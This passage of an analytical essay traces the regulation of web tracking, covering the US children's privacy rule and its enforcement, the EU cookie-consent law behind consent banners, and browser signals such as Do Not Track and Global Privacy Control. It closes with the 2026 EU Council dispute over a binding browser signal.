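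Congress left the details to the FTC, whose first rule took effect in April 2000. A parent could consent by mailing a signed form, using a credit card or calling a toll-free number. Collecting consent in these ways was expensive, and some sites closed their chat rooms or turned away younger children instead.

The FTC started enforcing the rule within a year. Muris reported four penalty cases in 2001, including ones against the search company LookSmart ($35,000) and the stationery brand Lisa Frank ($30,000). These sums were small, but the FTC generally could not seek any civil penalty the first time a company broke a privacy promise to an adult.

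### A definition the FTC could change

The original children's rule had the same gap as the NAI's principles. It treated a cookie number as personal information only if the company had linked it to information such as a name or an email address. A network could therefore track a child from one cartoon site to the next as "browser 82" without asking a parent.

But Congress had given the FTC a way to fix this. The statute lists the kinds of information it covers and lets the agency add other identifiers that could be used to contact a particular person, physically or online. The FTC opened a review in 2010, earlier than planned, largely because of smartphones. In December 2012 it adopted a new rule covering any persistent identifier that could be used to recognize a user over time and across different sites. The rule took effect the following July.

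From then on, an advertising network that knew it was on a children's site could still show contextual ads and limit how often a child saw the same one, but it needed a parent's consent to use a cookie to build a profile. The website was also responsible for what outside companies collected on its pages. These rules are close to the default that Kristol's group had wanted for everyone in 1997, and they became law for children without another vote in Congress.

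In 2018 Reyes and colleagues published *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"*, an automated test of 5,855 popular free children's apps for Android phones. Most were potentially violating the law, mainly because developers had included other companies' advertising or analytics software without configuring it properly. The law, like the NAI's principles, did not produce good behavior by itself, but it let the FTC take violators to court.

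The agency revised the rule again in January 2025. Companies now need separate parental consent before they disclose a child's data to third parties for purposes such as targeted advertising, and they may not keep the data indefinitely. The definition of personal information now includes biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voiceprints. Companies had until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of the changes. The review began in 2019, so even an agency with clear authority took more than five years to update its own rule.

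### An age limit it could not

The FTC has never been able to change the age of 13, because Congress wrote it into the statute. The age was a compromise. In its 1998 recommendation, the FTC had proposed requiring parental consent for children 12 and under, and a weaker protection for teenagers, whose parents would be notified and could remove the data. Ed Markey, who sponsored the bill in the House, wanted to protect children up to 16. Online businesses objected, as did civil liberties groups, who feared that requiring parental consent would keep teenagers from looking up birth control or abortion. Markey told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2019 that he had known at the time that 13 was too young, but it was the best he could get.

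The law's knowledge standard caused as much trouble as its age limit. The operator of a general website has no duty to find out how old its users are, and the law applies only if the operator actually knows that a user is under 13. Asking for a date of birth may therefore give a company legal duties that it would have avoided by not asking. Many social networks chose to ask for a birth date, refuse anyone who gave an age under 13, and accept the answers without checking them.

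Children learned to lie about their age, often with their parents' help. In *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (2011), boyd, Hargittai and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 American parents. Among those with a 12-year-old, 55% said the child had a Facebook account, although the site's minimum age was 13. Most of these parents knew when the child signed up, and most helped create the account. A law intended to put parents in charge led many of them to teach their children to get around it. The false birth date also stays on file, so a child who claims to be 13 at age 10 will be listed as 18 at age 15.

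This is good evidence that early rules entrench bad norms. The age threshold that Congress set in 1998, before most children were online, became the usual minimum age for social networks and remained so long after the law's sponsor had disowned it.

### YouTube

The largest test of the law came in September 2019, when Google and its subsidiary YouTube agreed to pay $170 million to the FTC and New York State. YouTube had told an advertising company that it had no users under 13, but had boasted to toy makers of its popularity with children. It had also used cookies to track viewers of channels plainly meant for children so that it could show those viewers behavioral ads.

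The case against YouTube was about persistent identifiers, which the FTC had brought fully under the rule only in 2013. The knowledge standard had let YouTube call itself a general service for years. The penalty equaled about nine hours of that year's revenue for Google's parent company, and two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it was too weak.

The change in YouTube's business mattered more than the money. Since January 2020 creators have had to label videos made for children, and YouTube does not show behavioral ads on them. This is a rare case of a regulator removing tracking from a large, established service. Johnson, Lin and colleagues found in *COPPAcalypse?* (2023) that creators of children's channels then produced about 13% less content, and that views of those channels fell by about 22%. YouTube had also switched off other personalized features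 on those videos, so lost advertising revenue may not explain all of the decline. Children's video on YouTube still survived, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that practices left unregulated become too hard to change.

Enforcement has continued under the labeling system. In September 2025 Disney agreed to pay $10 million over videos it had failed to mark as made for children. Raising the age limit has been harder. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a package that would have extended the law's protection to everyone under 17 and banned targeted advertising to them, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

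### Was the children's law simply easier to pass?

A skeptic could say that timing has little to do with any of this. On this view, Congress acted early for children because it was easy, and the law survived for the same reason. Almost nobody wants to defend collecting a seven-year-old's address, and children's sites were a small part of the market, so the advertising networks had little reason to fight.

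This is a persuasive account of why the bill passed. The FTC made its two requests less than two years apart and with similar evidence, but Congress enacted the children's law within months and never enacted the one for adults. This history gives little reason to think that a timely request would have been enough to get a general law passed in 1998 or 2000.

Popularity explains much less about what happened afterwards. The age limit and the definition of personal information are in the same law, and both had public sympathy for children behind them. The FTC updated the definition within about three years of starting its review, while the age limit has not changed since 1998, even with 91 senators in favor of changing it. The difference is that the FTC could update the definition itself, but only Congress could change the age limit.

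The general law that the FTC requested in May 2000 would also have given an agency that power. The commissioners wanted Congress to write it in general terms, without naming particular technologies, so that the agency could adapt the rules later. That law might have started with unreadable notices and the same failure to cover cookie numbers. The agency could then have corrected both, though against a much richer and more determined industry than the one that made children's websites.

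## How Europe's cookie rule became the consent banner

Unlike Congress, the European Union passed a law on tracking that covered adults. The ePrivacy Directive dates from 2002, when online advertising was still a small business. Consent banners, which the directive doesn't mention and no legislature ever voted for, came out of two decades of argument over one paragraph, Article 5(3). Lawmakers reworded it once, and governments, regulators and advertisers then disagreed about what the change meant.

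### From opt-in to a right to refuse

The European Commission's 2000 proposal left out cookies. *European Parliament plans vote Nov. 13 to ban cookies* (McCullagh, 2001) named W.G. van Velzen, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, as the person trying to restrict them. The amendment to do so, which appears in a committee report of the European Parliament (2001), would have prohibited anyone from storing or reading information on a user's device without the user's "prior, explicit consent". The only exception was for storage whose sole purpose was to carry out or facilitate a transmission. The committee reasoned that a person's device is part of their private life, so cookies, spyware and hidden identifiers can intrude on it.

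Parliament approved this text in September 2001, sent the whole bill back to committee, and passed it again in November. The final vote was 339 to 92, with 89 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Parliament chooses national option for authorising "e-spamming"* (2001).

By then the advertising industry was running a campaign called "Save Our Cookies". Its best argument was that online shopping baskets depend on cookies and might not be covered by the exception. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Pending European Union Legislation Would Restrict Key Technology Used by Web Sites* (2001) pointed out this uncertainty.

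The industry's figures were weaker. Chapman (2001) reported that the industry told legislators the rule could cost €302 million a year. In *Marketers get a wake-up call from EU cookie legislation*, Meadows-Klue (2002), European president of the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the trade association behind the campaign, put the cost to British advertising alone at £187 million. But he also gave British online advertising spending for the first half of 2001 as £90.2 million, so the predicted loss was about as large as a full year's spending at that rate. He was more accurate when he warned that asking for consent would create "waves of interrupting messages and error screens".

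In December 2001 the Council, where the national governments vote, replaced the opt-in with an opt-out, as the European Audiovisual Observatory noted at the time. Parliament accepted the change the following May. Under the European Union's *Directive 2002/58/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), a website had to give users clear information about its cookies and offer them "the right to refuse". The law also gained a second exception, for storage strictly necessary to provide a service the user has explicitly requested, which covered the shopping basket. Lawmakers could have combined that exception with the opt-in, and they did roughly that seven years later.

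The right to refuse cookies made very little difference. In Britain the regulator let websites offer this right after setting the cookie, so a site only had to add some information to its privacy policy, according to the law firm CMS. The directive's preamble also let sites turn away visitors who refused.

### The word "consent"

Google's purchase of DoubleClick in 2007 set off a run of similar deals and drew attention back to tracking (Klonick 2025, *Ban Cookie Banners*). The EU was revising its telecommunications laws at the time, and Alexander Alvaro, a member of the European Parliament, championed an amendment that would have required prior consent for cookies. The IAB's European arm opposed it (ClickZ, *EU Parliament Considers Requiring User Consent for Cookies*). IAB UK later maintained that the European Parliament and the Council had both specifically rejected such an amendment (*BIS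 consultation on implementing the revised EU electronic communications framework*).

The version that passed in November 2009 replaced the right to refuse with a consent requirement, but left out the word "prior". Storing or reading information now required that the user "has given his or her consent" after receiving clear information.

Twelve governments, including those of Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, immediately declared that the new text was "not intended to alter the existing requirement", and that users could still exercise consent as a right to refuse. They attached this statement to the Council of the European Union's *Adoption of the proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament* (2009), but the statement was not part of the directive, and more than half of the EU's 27 governments had not signed it. Viviane Reding, the European commissioner in charge, told reporters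 that month that for "spy cookies" there "must be a prior consent of the user, very clearly so", according to The Register (2009). She exempted the technical cookies that make websites work.

The national regulators sided with Reding. In June 2010 their joint advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party, published an opinion that required advertising networks to get consent before placing a tracking cookie. Three of the four major browsers accepted all cookies by default, but the regulators did not accept that people consent by leaving their browser's settings alone, since most don't know that anyone is tracking them. In a 2011 opinion, the regulators asked for methods that leave "no doubt of the data subject's intention to consent", as Out-Law reported.

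In the 2010 opinion, the regulators also suggested an alternative to the banner. They thought a browser might be able to collect valid consent if it rejected third-party cookies by default and users then chose to accept them from particular websites. This is close to the default that Kristol's group had written into its standard in 1997. But Article 5(3) put the duty on whoever stores or reads the information, which meant the networks, and browser makers had no obligation to help. The networks had no pages of their own on which to ask for consent, so websites ended up asking for them.

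Working Party opinions are influential but not binding, as Zuiderveen Borgesius explains. A directive takes effect through national laws, and these soon diverged. Britain accepted implied consent, while the Netherlands pressed for a strict opt-in. In April 2015 the Czech Republic still had an opt-out rule, although some Czech authorities unofficially treated opt-in as the standard (Fieldfisher's *EU Cookie Consent Tracking Table* (2015)).

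A website with readers in all of these countries needed one design that would work in most of them. According to Klonick, the industry had settled on a format by about 2014. A site displayed a prominent notice, linked to a cookie policy, and gave people some way to control cookies that weren't necessary. It also treated any action, such as staying on the site, as consent. Someone who ignored the notice and kept reading was therefore counted as agreeing, so tracking remained the default, as it had been in 2002, even though the law now required consent.

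### How a new definition changed the old rule

The GDPR ended this arrangement without specifically regulating cookies. The ePrivacy Directive relied on the definition of consent in the EU's general data protection law. When the GDPR replaced that law in May 2018, its stricter definition applied to cookies too. Consent now had to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people had to express it through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes no longer counted. Regulators could also fine companies up to 4% of their worldwide revenue for breaking the GDPR.

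The leading court case concerned a 2013 German lottery. People entered by typing their name and address into a form with two checkboxes underneath. The first box was empty and allowed sponsors to contact them, and they had to tick it to take part. The second was already ticked and allowed the organizer, Planet49, to set cookies that tracked them across its advertising partners' websites. A federation of consumer groups sued. A German appeals court accepted the second box, reasoning that people would realize they could untick it.

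In *Planet49* (2019), however, the European Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box was not valid consent under either the GDPR or the older definition that applied in 2013. The judges reasoned that nobody can tell whether a person who leaves the tick in place has agreed to it or even noticed it. Notices that treated continued browsing as consent had therefore probably never met the EU standard, even before the GDPR.

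The judgment also weakens Klonick's claim that the Working Party "unilaterally altered" the directive's meaning in 2010. The court called the 2009 wording "a substantive amendment" and concluded that companies could no longer presume consent. The regulators had therefore read the text correctly, and the twelve governments, whose statement Klonick relies on to show that lawmakers had intended no change, had misread it.

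After Planet49, a website that wanted to track Europeans needed their active consent, and the easiest way to get it was to ask them to click "Accept". The judges had not decided whether a company could make consent a condition of taking part. In 2020 the European Data Protection Board, the Working Party's successor, rejected "cookie walls" that shut out people who refuse, and confirmed that scrolling down a page is not consent.

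### What people choose depends on the buttons

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 60% of popular European websites displayed cookie notices within months of the GDPR taking effect. The researchers also ran experiments on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors. Visitors accepted tracking more often when they had a simple yes-or-no choice than when they had to approve each category or company separately. Highlighting a button or ticking boxes in advance also had a large effect. Fewer than 0.1% of visitors would have actively agreed to third-party cookies if the boxes had started empty and each purpose had its own choice, as the researchers thought the GDPR required.

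Most websites avoided such designs. *Dark Patterns After the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 popular British websites that used one of the five leading consent tools. Only 11.8% met three minimal conditions: consent required a clear action, refusing was as easy as accepting, and no boxes were ticked in advance. The study also tested several designs on 40 people. Removing the refuse button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while adding detailed choices to that screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but a much larger dataset has since given similar results.

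*Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (Jha, Trevisan and colleagues, 2024) analyzes more than 20 million decisions that people made on banners from illow.io, which supplies them to thousands of websites. More than 60% of people refused everything when they could do so with one click, but about 90% accepted when refusing took more than one. Two of the researchers worked for illow.io, and the company's records leave out everyone who ignored the banner. The comparison also relies on differences between countries, so it is not a true experiment, though a gap this wide is hard to explain by nationality.

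The researchers think that most people were just trying to get the banner off the screen. This explains the 90% well, but the 60% less completely. If accepting and refusing both take one click, a person in a hurry has no reason to favor either, so the majority for refusing probably reflects at least a mild dislike of tracking.

A refusal also has to have an effect. Jha and colleagues examined an archive of automated website visits and found that more than half of the sites with a consent tool set third-party cookies from possible trackers before the visitor had accepted anything. Some of these cookies may have been harmless, such as those that only record a consent choice. The visits also came from the United States, and the sites may be more careful with European visitors. But the team also attributes the early cookies to the difficulty of controlling outside companies' code and the lack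 of a standard way to enforce a visitor's choice.

### France makes refusing easier

In 2019 and 2020, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, issued guidance that refusing cookies must be as easy as accepting them. A banner with an "accept all" button therefore needs an equally simple way to refuse, such as a "reject all" button (Taylor Wessing, 2022). On google.fr, youtube.com and facebook.com, people could accept with one click but needed several to refuse.

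In January 2022 the CNIL announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook. The companies had three months to fix their banners or owe €100,000 for each day of delay. The CNIL acted under the French law implementing the ePrivacy Directive. Under the GDPR it would normally have had to leave the case to the regulator in Ireland, where both companies have their European headquarters.

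That April, Google began showing French YouTube visitors equally prominent "Reject all" and "Accept all" buttons. The company credited "specific direction" from the CNIL and promised the same choice on Search and YouTube throughout the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland (Adhya, 2022, *New cookie choices in Europe*). Google had to rebuild some of the systems that handle its cookies to make the change. Britain's regulator said it expected the rest of the industry to follow, according to Slaughter and May's *Google responds to CNIL cookie fine*.

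So a national regulator changed the banners of two of the world's most popular websites across Europe within months, without a new law. The fine was small for a company of Google's size, but it came with an order addressed to Google and a penalty for each day of delay. General guidance had not been enough, since the CNIL had given all websites until the end of March 2021 to comply and Google had kept its old banner.

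### The industry's Transparency and Consent Framework

Banners also had to work with real-time bidding, where every company in an auction needs to know what the visitor agreed to. In April 2018, a month before the GDPR applied, the IAB's European association launched a shared system for this, the Transparency and Consent Framework. It works roughly as follows:

1. A website installs a banner from a consent management platform, a company such as illow.io. The banner lists the purposes for which companies want data and the companies that want it.
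2. The visitor clicks, and the platform encodes the answer in a short line of characters called the TC String.
3. The TC String travels with the bid request to the companies in the auction. Each is supposed to look up whether it has permission and to respect the answer.

The last step is the weak point, because the website has already sent out the data and its operator cannot see what the recipients do with it.

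In February 2022 the Belgian data protection authority, which handled the case because IAB Europe is based in Brussels, fined the association €250,000. The authority found that the framework broke the GDPR, partly because its descriptions were too vague for people to understand what they were agreeing to. IAB Europe replied that it only published a standard and did not control anyone's data. It appealed, and a Belgian court referred two questions to the European Court of Justice.

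In March 2024 the judges ruled that a TC String is personal data if someone can link it to a person, for example through an IP address. They also ruled that IAB Europe shares responsibility for recording people's choices, because it sets the rules members must follow. But it is not automatically responsible for what members later do with the data. In May 2025 the Belgian court annulled the 2022 decision because of procedural flaws, but reached much the same conclusions itself and kept the fine.

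The body that writes an industry's consent standard can therefore be legally responsible for it, which is a useful precedent. But establishing this took seven years from the framework's launch, and websites kept using the framework throughout. The rulings also left the companies in the auctions separately responsible for their own use of the data.

The trade association that had campaigned against opt-in consent in 2001 was now running the main system for recording it. A market had also grown up around the rule. Jha and colleagues identified 84 consent management platforms and found one of them on more than 40% of the websites they examined in countries covered by the GDPR.

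Banners also spread well beyond those countries. Klonick argues that global companies found it cheaper to show one banner everywhere than to maintain a separate system for Europeans, and that many governments modeled their privacy laws on the GDPR. California's law, which took effect in 2020, lets people opt out of the sale of their data but does not require opt-in consent for cookies. Many companies nevertheless adapted their European banners to comply with it, and Americans now see many banners that no American law requires.

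### Do banners crowd out better rules?

Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University in New York, wants Europe to abolish cookie banners. Her most important argument is that the banners, a mostly symbolic measure that should have been a minimum, have become a political obstacle to stronger rules. In her view, once banners are everywhere, officials can point to them as proof that they have dealt with online privacy. Companies that have paid to comply would rather keep a rule they know than learn a new one. People who might have worked on limits to behavioral advertising spend their time adjusting and policing banners.

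This is rule lock-in, and the IAB's change of role shows how it can happen. There is less evidence that banners have prevented better laws. The EU adopted the GDPR fourteen years after its first cookie rule, and in 2022 it banned online platforms from using profiling to target advertising at minors. Klonick credits banners with making the public more aware of tracking, which she thinks helped the GDPR and California's law win acceptance. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that banners block reform. The Commission's 2017 proposal to replace the ePrivacy Directive, which it abandoned in 2025, is better evidence for her claim. Banners may have reduced the pressure to finish that law, but governments also disagreed about it and the industry lobbied against it.

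She also argues that banners "regulate the wrong thing", because trackers have moved on from cookies to methods such as fingerprinting. This criticism applies more to the banners than to the law. Article 5(3) covers any storing or reading of information on a person's device, so a company that reads a device's settings to recognize it may well need consent too. Her point is stronger for methods that work mainly from a company's own servers.

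Klonick cites an estimate, extrapolated from average browsing habits, that Europeans spend 575 million hours a year clicking through banners, or a little over an hour per person. An hour a year would be worth spending for real control over tracking, but not if the clicks achieve nothing.

Defenders of the consent rule can answer that the clicks achieve so little because companies design banners to wear people down and regulators rarely stop them. The evidence supports much of this. Most of the banners Nouwens and colleagues examined broke the rules. When people can refuse with a single click, most of those who respond to the banner do so, and the CNIL got Google to offer that option under existing law.

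But the text of the law is partly to blame. It never specified how people should give consent, which left the design of the banners to companies that profit when people agree. It also requires a separate answer for every website, so even with perfect enforcement people would face a long series of well-designed banners. Regulators would have to check millions of sites to enforce it.

Klonick's remedy has a similar weakness. If Europe only repealed the consent requirement, tracking would again be on by default, and the people who now refuse it would lose a protection they use. She also wants other safeguards, including browser signals and bans on practices such as real-time bidding. Her proposal would be much safer if Europe put these in place before removing the banners.

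### Early on paper, late in practice

In practice, Europe regulated tracking late, even though it adopted Article 5(3) in 2002, two years before Facebook existed and five years before Google bought DoubleClick. That version required almost nothing. The opt-in requirement came in 2009, but most websites ignored its plain meaning until 2018, and Google didn't give visitors a refuse button equal to its accept button until 2022.

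The rule also partly targeted the wrong thing. Lawmakers wanted to protect the device from intrusion, which makes sense for spyware, but the main harm from advertising cookies comes from linking a person's visits to many different sites. Kristol's group had targeted that linking in 1997 by restricting only third-party cookies. The European rule generally requires a site to ask for consent even for a cookie that it uses only to count its own visitors, unless a national regulator has made an exception. People who mainly object to being tracked across sites therefore have to answer many requests about cookies that don't track them that way.

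This gives some support to the claim that early rules lock in bad norms. Lawmakers changed the kind of permission a site needs, but they kept the rule focused on the device and still had every site ask separately. In September 2025 the Commission opened a review of what it called "outdated rules on the use of cookies", which suggests that it no longer wanted to defend them as they stood. But much of what people dislike about banners came from the industry's format, which regulators tolerated for years, rather than from anything Parliament wrote in 2001.

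This case weakens the claim that waiting yields better rules. By 2010 regulators knew that most people never change a default, and they had identified the browser as a possible place to ask for consent. Lawmakers did not give them the power to require browsers to ask, either then or when they wrote the GDPR.

An opt-in rule in 2002 might have worked no better, filling websites with the interruptions that Meadows-Klue predicted, only sooner. But Britain's online advertisers spent less than £200 million a year at the time, and many sites might have found it easier to drop third-party cookies than to ask every visitor about them.

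## Browser signals, from Do Not Track to the 2026 fight over cookie banners

When Europe's regulators suggested in 2010 that browsers might collect consent, the idea was already about a decade old. In the early 2000s the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) had standardized the Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P. A website would describe its data practices in a format that software could read, and the browser would accept or reject the site's cookies based on its user's settings. *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues, 2025) reports that websites found the format complicated, browsers supported it unevenly, and some users found the software annoying. P3P died out and was succeeded by much simpler browser signals, which are short messages that a browser sends automatically to state its user's choice about tracking.

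### Do Not Track

Do Not Track, which dates from 2009, was a browser setting. When a user switched it on, the browser added the line "DNT: 1" to every request it sent, including requests for an advertising network's pictures. In the earlier example, the network would have received the cookie "browser 82" along with a statement that this person did not want to be tracked.

Under the 1997 cookie standard, browsers were to refuse the ad network's cookie, which would have worked without the network's cooperation. Do Not Track left the cookie in place and relied on the network to choose not to track people.

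Most major browsers added the setting, and a W3C working group tried to agree on what companies should do when they received the signal. Its members disagreed about what "tracking" meant. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting the data, while advertisers were more willing to stop showing targeted ads, which was all that the Network Advertising Initiative's opt-out had required. Zimmeck and colleagues write that the standard left the definition to individual companies and regulators.

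In 2012 Microsoft turned Do Not Track on by default in Internet Explorer. Advertisers objected that the signal now reflected Microsoft's preference and not the user's. They had a point, since a website can't learn what a particular person wants from a signal that the browser sends for everyone. But people who leave a setting off by default haven't made a choice either, and the same companies had for years been tracking people who never changed their settings.

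The argument over Microsoft's default gave companies a reason to ignore Do Not Track, and almost no law required them to honor it. A 2013 California law made websites disclose how they responded to the signal, but a site could comply by disclosing that it ignored it. Zimmeck and colleagues found only one court decision that gave the signal any legal effect, a German ruling against LinkedIn. The W3C closed the working group in 2019, and browser makers have since been removing the setting.

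### California puts a law behind the signal

Global Privacy Control (GPC), which appeared in 2020, works almost the same way as Do Not Track. The browser adds a 1 to each request if the user has switched the signal on, and adds nothing otherwise. Do Not Track also had a value for "tracking allowed", which GPC dropped, partly to give companies less information for fingerprinting a device. GPC also lets a page's own code check the setting, which is faster than waiting for the server to pass it on.

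The draft standard describes GPC as a request not to sell or share a person's data, or use it to target ads across different contexts. It leaves the precise meaning to lawmakers, and California has defined it. The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, gives people the right to tell a company to stop selling their data. "Selling" can include exchanges in which no money changes hands. Zimmeck and colleagues give the example of a website that gets a free analytics tool and in return passes its visitors' IP addresses to the tool's maker.

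At first people had to use this right one company at a time. Tests by Consumer Reports, cited in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 566 (Lowenthal)* (2025), found that many people could not find the right links. In 2020 the state's Department of Justice used its power to write regulations under the act to require companies to treat a browser signal as a valid opt-out. Companies have had to comply with GPC since January 2021.

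The first well-known penalty came in August 2022, when the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million and agreed to change its practices. The California Attorney General alleged that Sephora had let outside companies track its customers, including whether they put prenatal vitamins in their shopping baskets, without telling them that this counted as selling their data. Sephora had also ignored GPC signals and had not fixed the problem within the 30 days the law then allowed. On the same day, the Attorney General sent warnings to other companies that were ignoring the signal. Colorado, Connecticut, New Jersey and Oregon have since made GPC binding too.

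Some websites responded by posting a small file declaring that they honor GPC. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) counted 18 such files in its sample in November 2022 and 56 by the time enforcement of California's amended law began. In *Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU?*, Zimmeck, who founded GPC, writes that at least 385,000 websites have implemented it. However, a declaration does not prove that a site obeys the signal, and a site can receive the signal only if the visitor's browser sends it.

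Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Apple's Safari, which together had more than 90% of the desktop market, declined to build in Global Privacy Control (GPC), so their users had to find and install an extension. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 to require such a setting in browsers and mobile operating systems, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that developers should work out the design for phones before regulators did.

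The legislature tried again with a bill that covered only browsers. LegiScan's *CA AB566* (2025) shows that the Assembly approved the final version by 57 votes to 3 and that it became law on October 8, 2025. From January 1, 2027, every browser, on both computers and phones, must offer the signal, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California’s Opt Me Out Act* (2026). *Civil Code section 1798.136*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires the setting to be "easy for a reasonable person to locate and configure". A browser maker that complies is not liable if a website ignores the signal.

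The law does not require browsers to switch the signal on, so tracking remains the default in California. Some browsers that people choose for their privacy, such as Brave, send GPC by default, much as Microsoft did with Do Not Track in 2012. California's privacy act refers to signals sent with the consumer's consent, so the old argument about defaults could return if a preinstalled browser also sent GPC by default.

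### Europe's attempts to make a signal binding

In 2017 the European Commission proposed an ePrivacy Regulation to replace the directive behind the consent banner. The European Parliament wanted it to include a binding signal similar to Do Not Track, but this failed against strong resistance from industry, as Dachwitz (2026) recounts in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*. Governments could not agree on the regulation in the Council, and the Commission withdrew it in February 2025, according to Secure Privacy's *EU Digital Omnibus what Article 88a changes for cookie consent 2026*.

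Germany meanwhile created a legal framework for consent managers, services that store a person's choices and pass them to websites. At the last moment, the digital ministry made the signals nonbinding. By June 2026, the federal data protection commissioner had certified only one service.

In November 2025 the Commission tried again, as part of a package of changes to EU digital laws called the Digital Omnibus. Its Article 88b would have worked roughly as follows:

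1. A person sets their choices about tracking in a browser or another tool, with the option of treating particular websites and purposes differently.
2. The browser sends those choices to each website in a standard format.
3. The website has to accept and respect them, so it has no need to ask again with a banner.

Browser makers, other than small and medium-sized ones, would have had to build in the signal. News media and other media services could have ignored it, because the Commission did not want to undermine the advertising that pays for journalism. A companion provision, Article 88a, would have required websites to let users refuse with one click and to wait six months before asking again.

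Websites would have had two years to comply with the change and browser makers four, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. California has also required websites to honor the signal several years before browsers must send it.

The EU's data protection authorities welcomed a machine-readable signal, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. In *Digital Omnibus reshapes EU cookie rules but leaves banner fatigue largely intact*, the lawyers Schöttle and Calabro (2025) expected many notices to remain even with the signal. A website would still have to tell visitors what it does with their data before doing it, and let them withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. A pop-up is a convenient way to do both. But Schöttle and Calabro also saw an advantage in the signal, because websites currently store a refusal in a cookie, so people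 who clear their cookies to protect their privacy face the same banners again. Clearing cookies also used to delete the American industry's opt-out.

### What would an easy refusal cost?

In a lobbying paper against Article 88b, Google argues that people asked about the whole web at once will naturally say no. According to the figure it cites, about 70% of Europeans currently consent on website banners. Its main comparison is with Apple, which since 2021 has made apps ask people for permission before tracking them, and about 78% refuse.

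From that experience, the paper projects that consent rates would fall by 60 to 65%, leaving roughly a quarter of people consenting. It also projects that European businesses would lose €40 billion to €50 billion a year, or 30 to 35% of the revenue they generate through digital advertising. Implement Consulting Group produced the paper on Google's behalf, as PPC Land noted.

The privacy group noyb, chaired by the Austrian activist Max Schrems, called the figures "completely far-fetched". It accused Google of assuming that the signal would turn off all advertising, although the Commission's text let people consent to individual websites and purposes. One of Google's better arguments was a survey in which 69% of people said they did not make the same privacy choice everywhere, but Article 88b would still have let them choose differently for different sites.

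Still, noyb says that only 3 to 10% of people want tracking and that misleading banners push consent as high as 90%. If so, a browser signal that accurately reported what people want would reduce consent at least as much as Google fears, and the two agree on more than they admit. The evidence on banners also suggests this, since people refuse far more often when it takes one click. Much of the income Google wants to protect therefore depends on people agreeing to tracking they would refuse if refusing were easier.

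The €40 billion to €50 billion figure measures what advertisers earn from customers their ads bring in, not what publishers earn by showing the ads. If a shoe shop loses a sale because its ads are less precise, the customer may buy shoes from another shop, so Europe as a whole would probably lose less than the total.

Six researchers in Germany and Austria disputed the premise that consent would fall. In April 2026 they answered an open letter from 19 industry associations with their own, described in ECDF's *Researchers counter advertising industry* (2026). They cited a long-term study of about 1,000 people in which well-designed consent tools raised consent by up to 20% compared with current banners. That would help advertisers, but 20% was the maximum for well-designed tools, and a plain yes-or-no setting in Chrome might produce very different results. The researchers also wanted to bar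 dominant platforms such as Apple and Google from running their own consent tools, which would give them even more power over the market.

In early June, academics at many European universities published a second open letter. They argued that the existing consent system fails the people it is supposed to protect, and called Article 88b a unique opportunity to replace it.

Publishers had more to worry about than Google did. In Agence Europe's *European media associations call for changes to consent model*, newspaper, magazine and broadcasting groups called the new articles "disproportionate and unworkable" and feared for their digital revenue. IAB Europe's *Joint statement Digital Omnibus Article 88b* warned that the rules would most hurt firms that can't afford to serve people who refuse tracking, including independent media.

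The exemption for media would not have fully protected them. In the earlier example, the newspaper could show an ad for running shoes only because the network had also recorded the visit to the shoe shop. If the shop had to honor a refusal, the network would have nothing to match, even if all the newspaper's readers consented. Google's paper makes this argument with an almost identical example. noyb was wrong to say that media would not be affected at all.

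How much publishers would lose is less clear. According to Zimmeck, they earn only about 4% more from targeted ads than from contextual or generic ones, while Google cites research that ad space without valid consent sells for 50 to 60% less. The two figures aren't directly comparable. In Europe, a refusal can also stop a site from using cookies to record how often someone has seen an ad or whether it led to a purchase, and advertisers pay less for any ad they can't measure, even a contextual one. Lawmakers could reduce publishers' losses by letting sites do some of this measurement without consent.

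Zimmeck also points out that no American state with GPC has seen its online advertising disrupted. This is encouraging but not yet a strong test, because the browsers most Americans use didn't offer the signal. California's 2027 requirement will be a better test.

### The Council keeps the banner

On June 1, 2026, the secretariat of the Council of the EU asked national governments whether they wanted to keep the signal. Its note, *Guidance for further work* (2026), called the provision the only part of the Commission's proposal that aimed to make things concretely simpler for users, but also reported that many governments had complained about the lack of an impact assessment. The same day, a group of businesses warned in an open letter, Alliance Digitale's *Ensuring that the Digital Omnibus Truly Delivers Simplification* (2026), that Articles 88a and 88b would create legal uncertainty and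 harm the economy.

A Council draft of June 18 deleted Article 88b. According to noyb, Germany, France and Poland had asked for this. The European consumer organization BEUC (2026) had urged governments to keep the article. In September, a coalition of 19 organizations, companies and academics asked lawmakers to restore it (noyb, *Civil society coalition urges EU to kill the cookie banner!*, 2026).

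On October 21, the governments agreed on a position that left out the browser signal. They also dropped the plan to move the cookie rules into the GDPR, as Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Websites would still need consent for most tracking cookies, with six exceptions, including measuring contextual ads and limiting how often a person sees them. A site would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again.

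Those exceptions would remove some banners and address part of publishers' concern about measurement. They would also have made the Commission's signal less costly, because people who refused tracking could still have seen contextual ads that advertisers could measure. The Council adopted the exceptions but rejected the signal.

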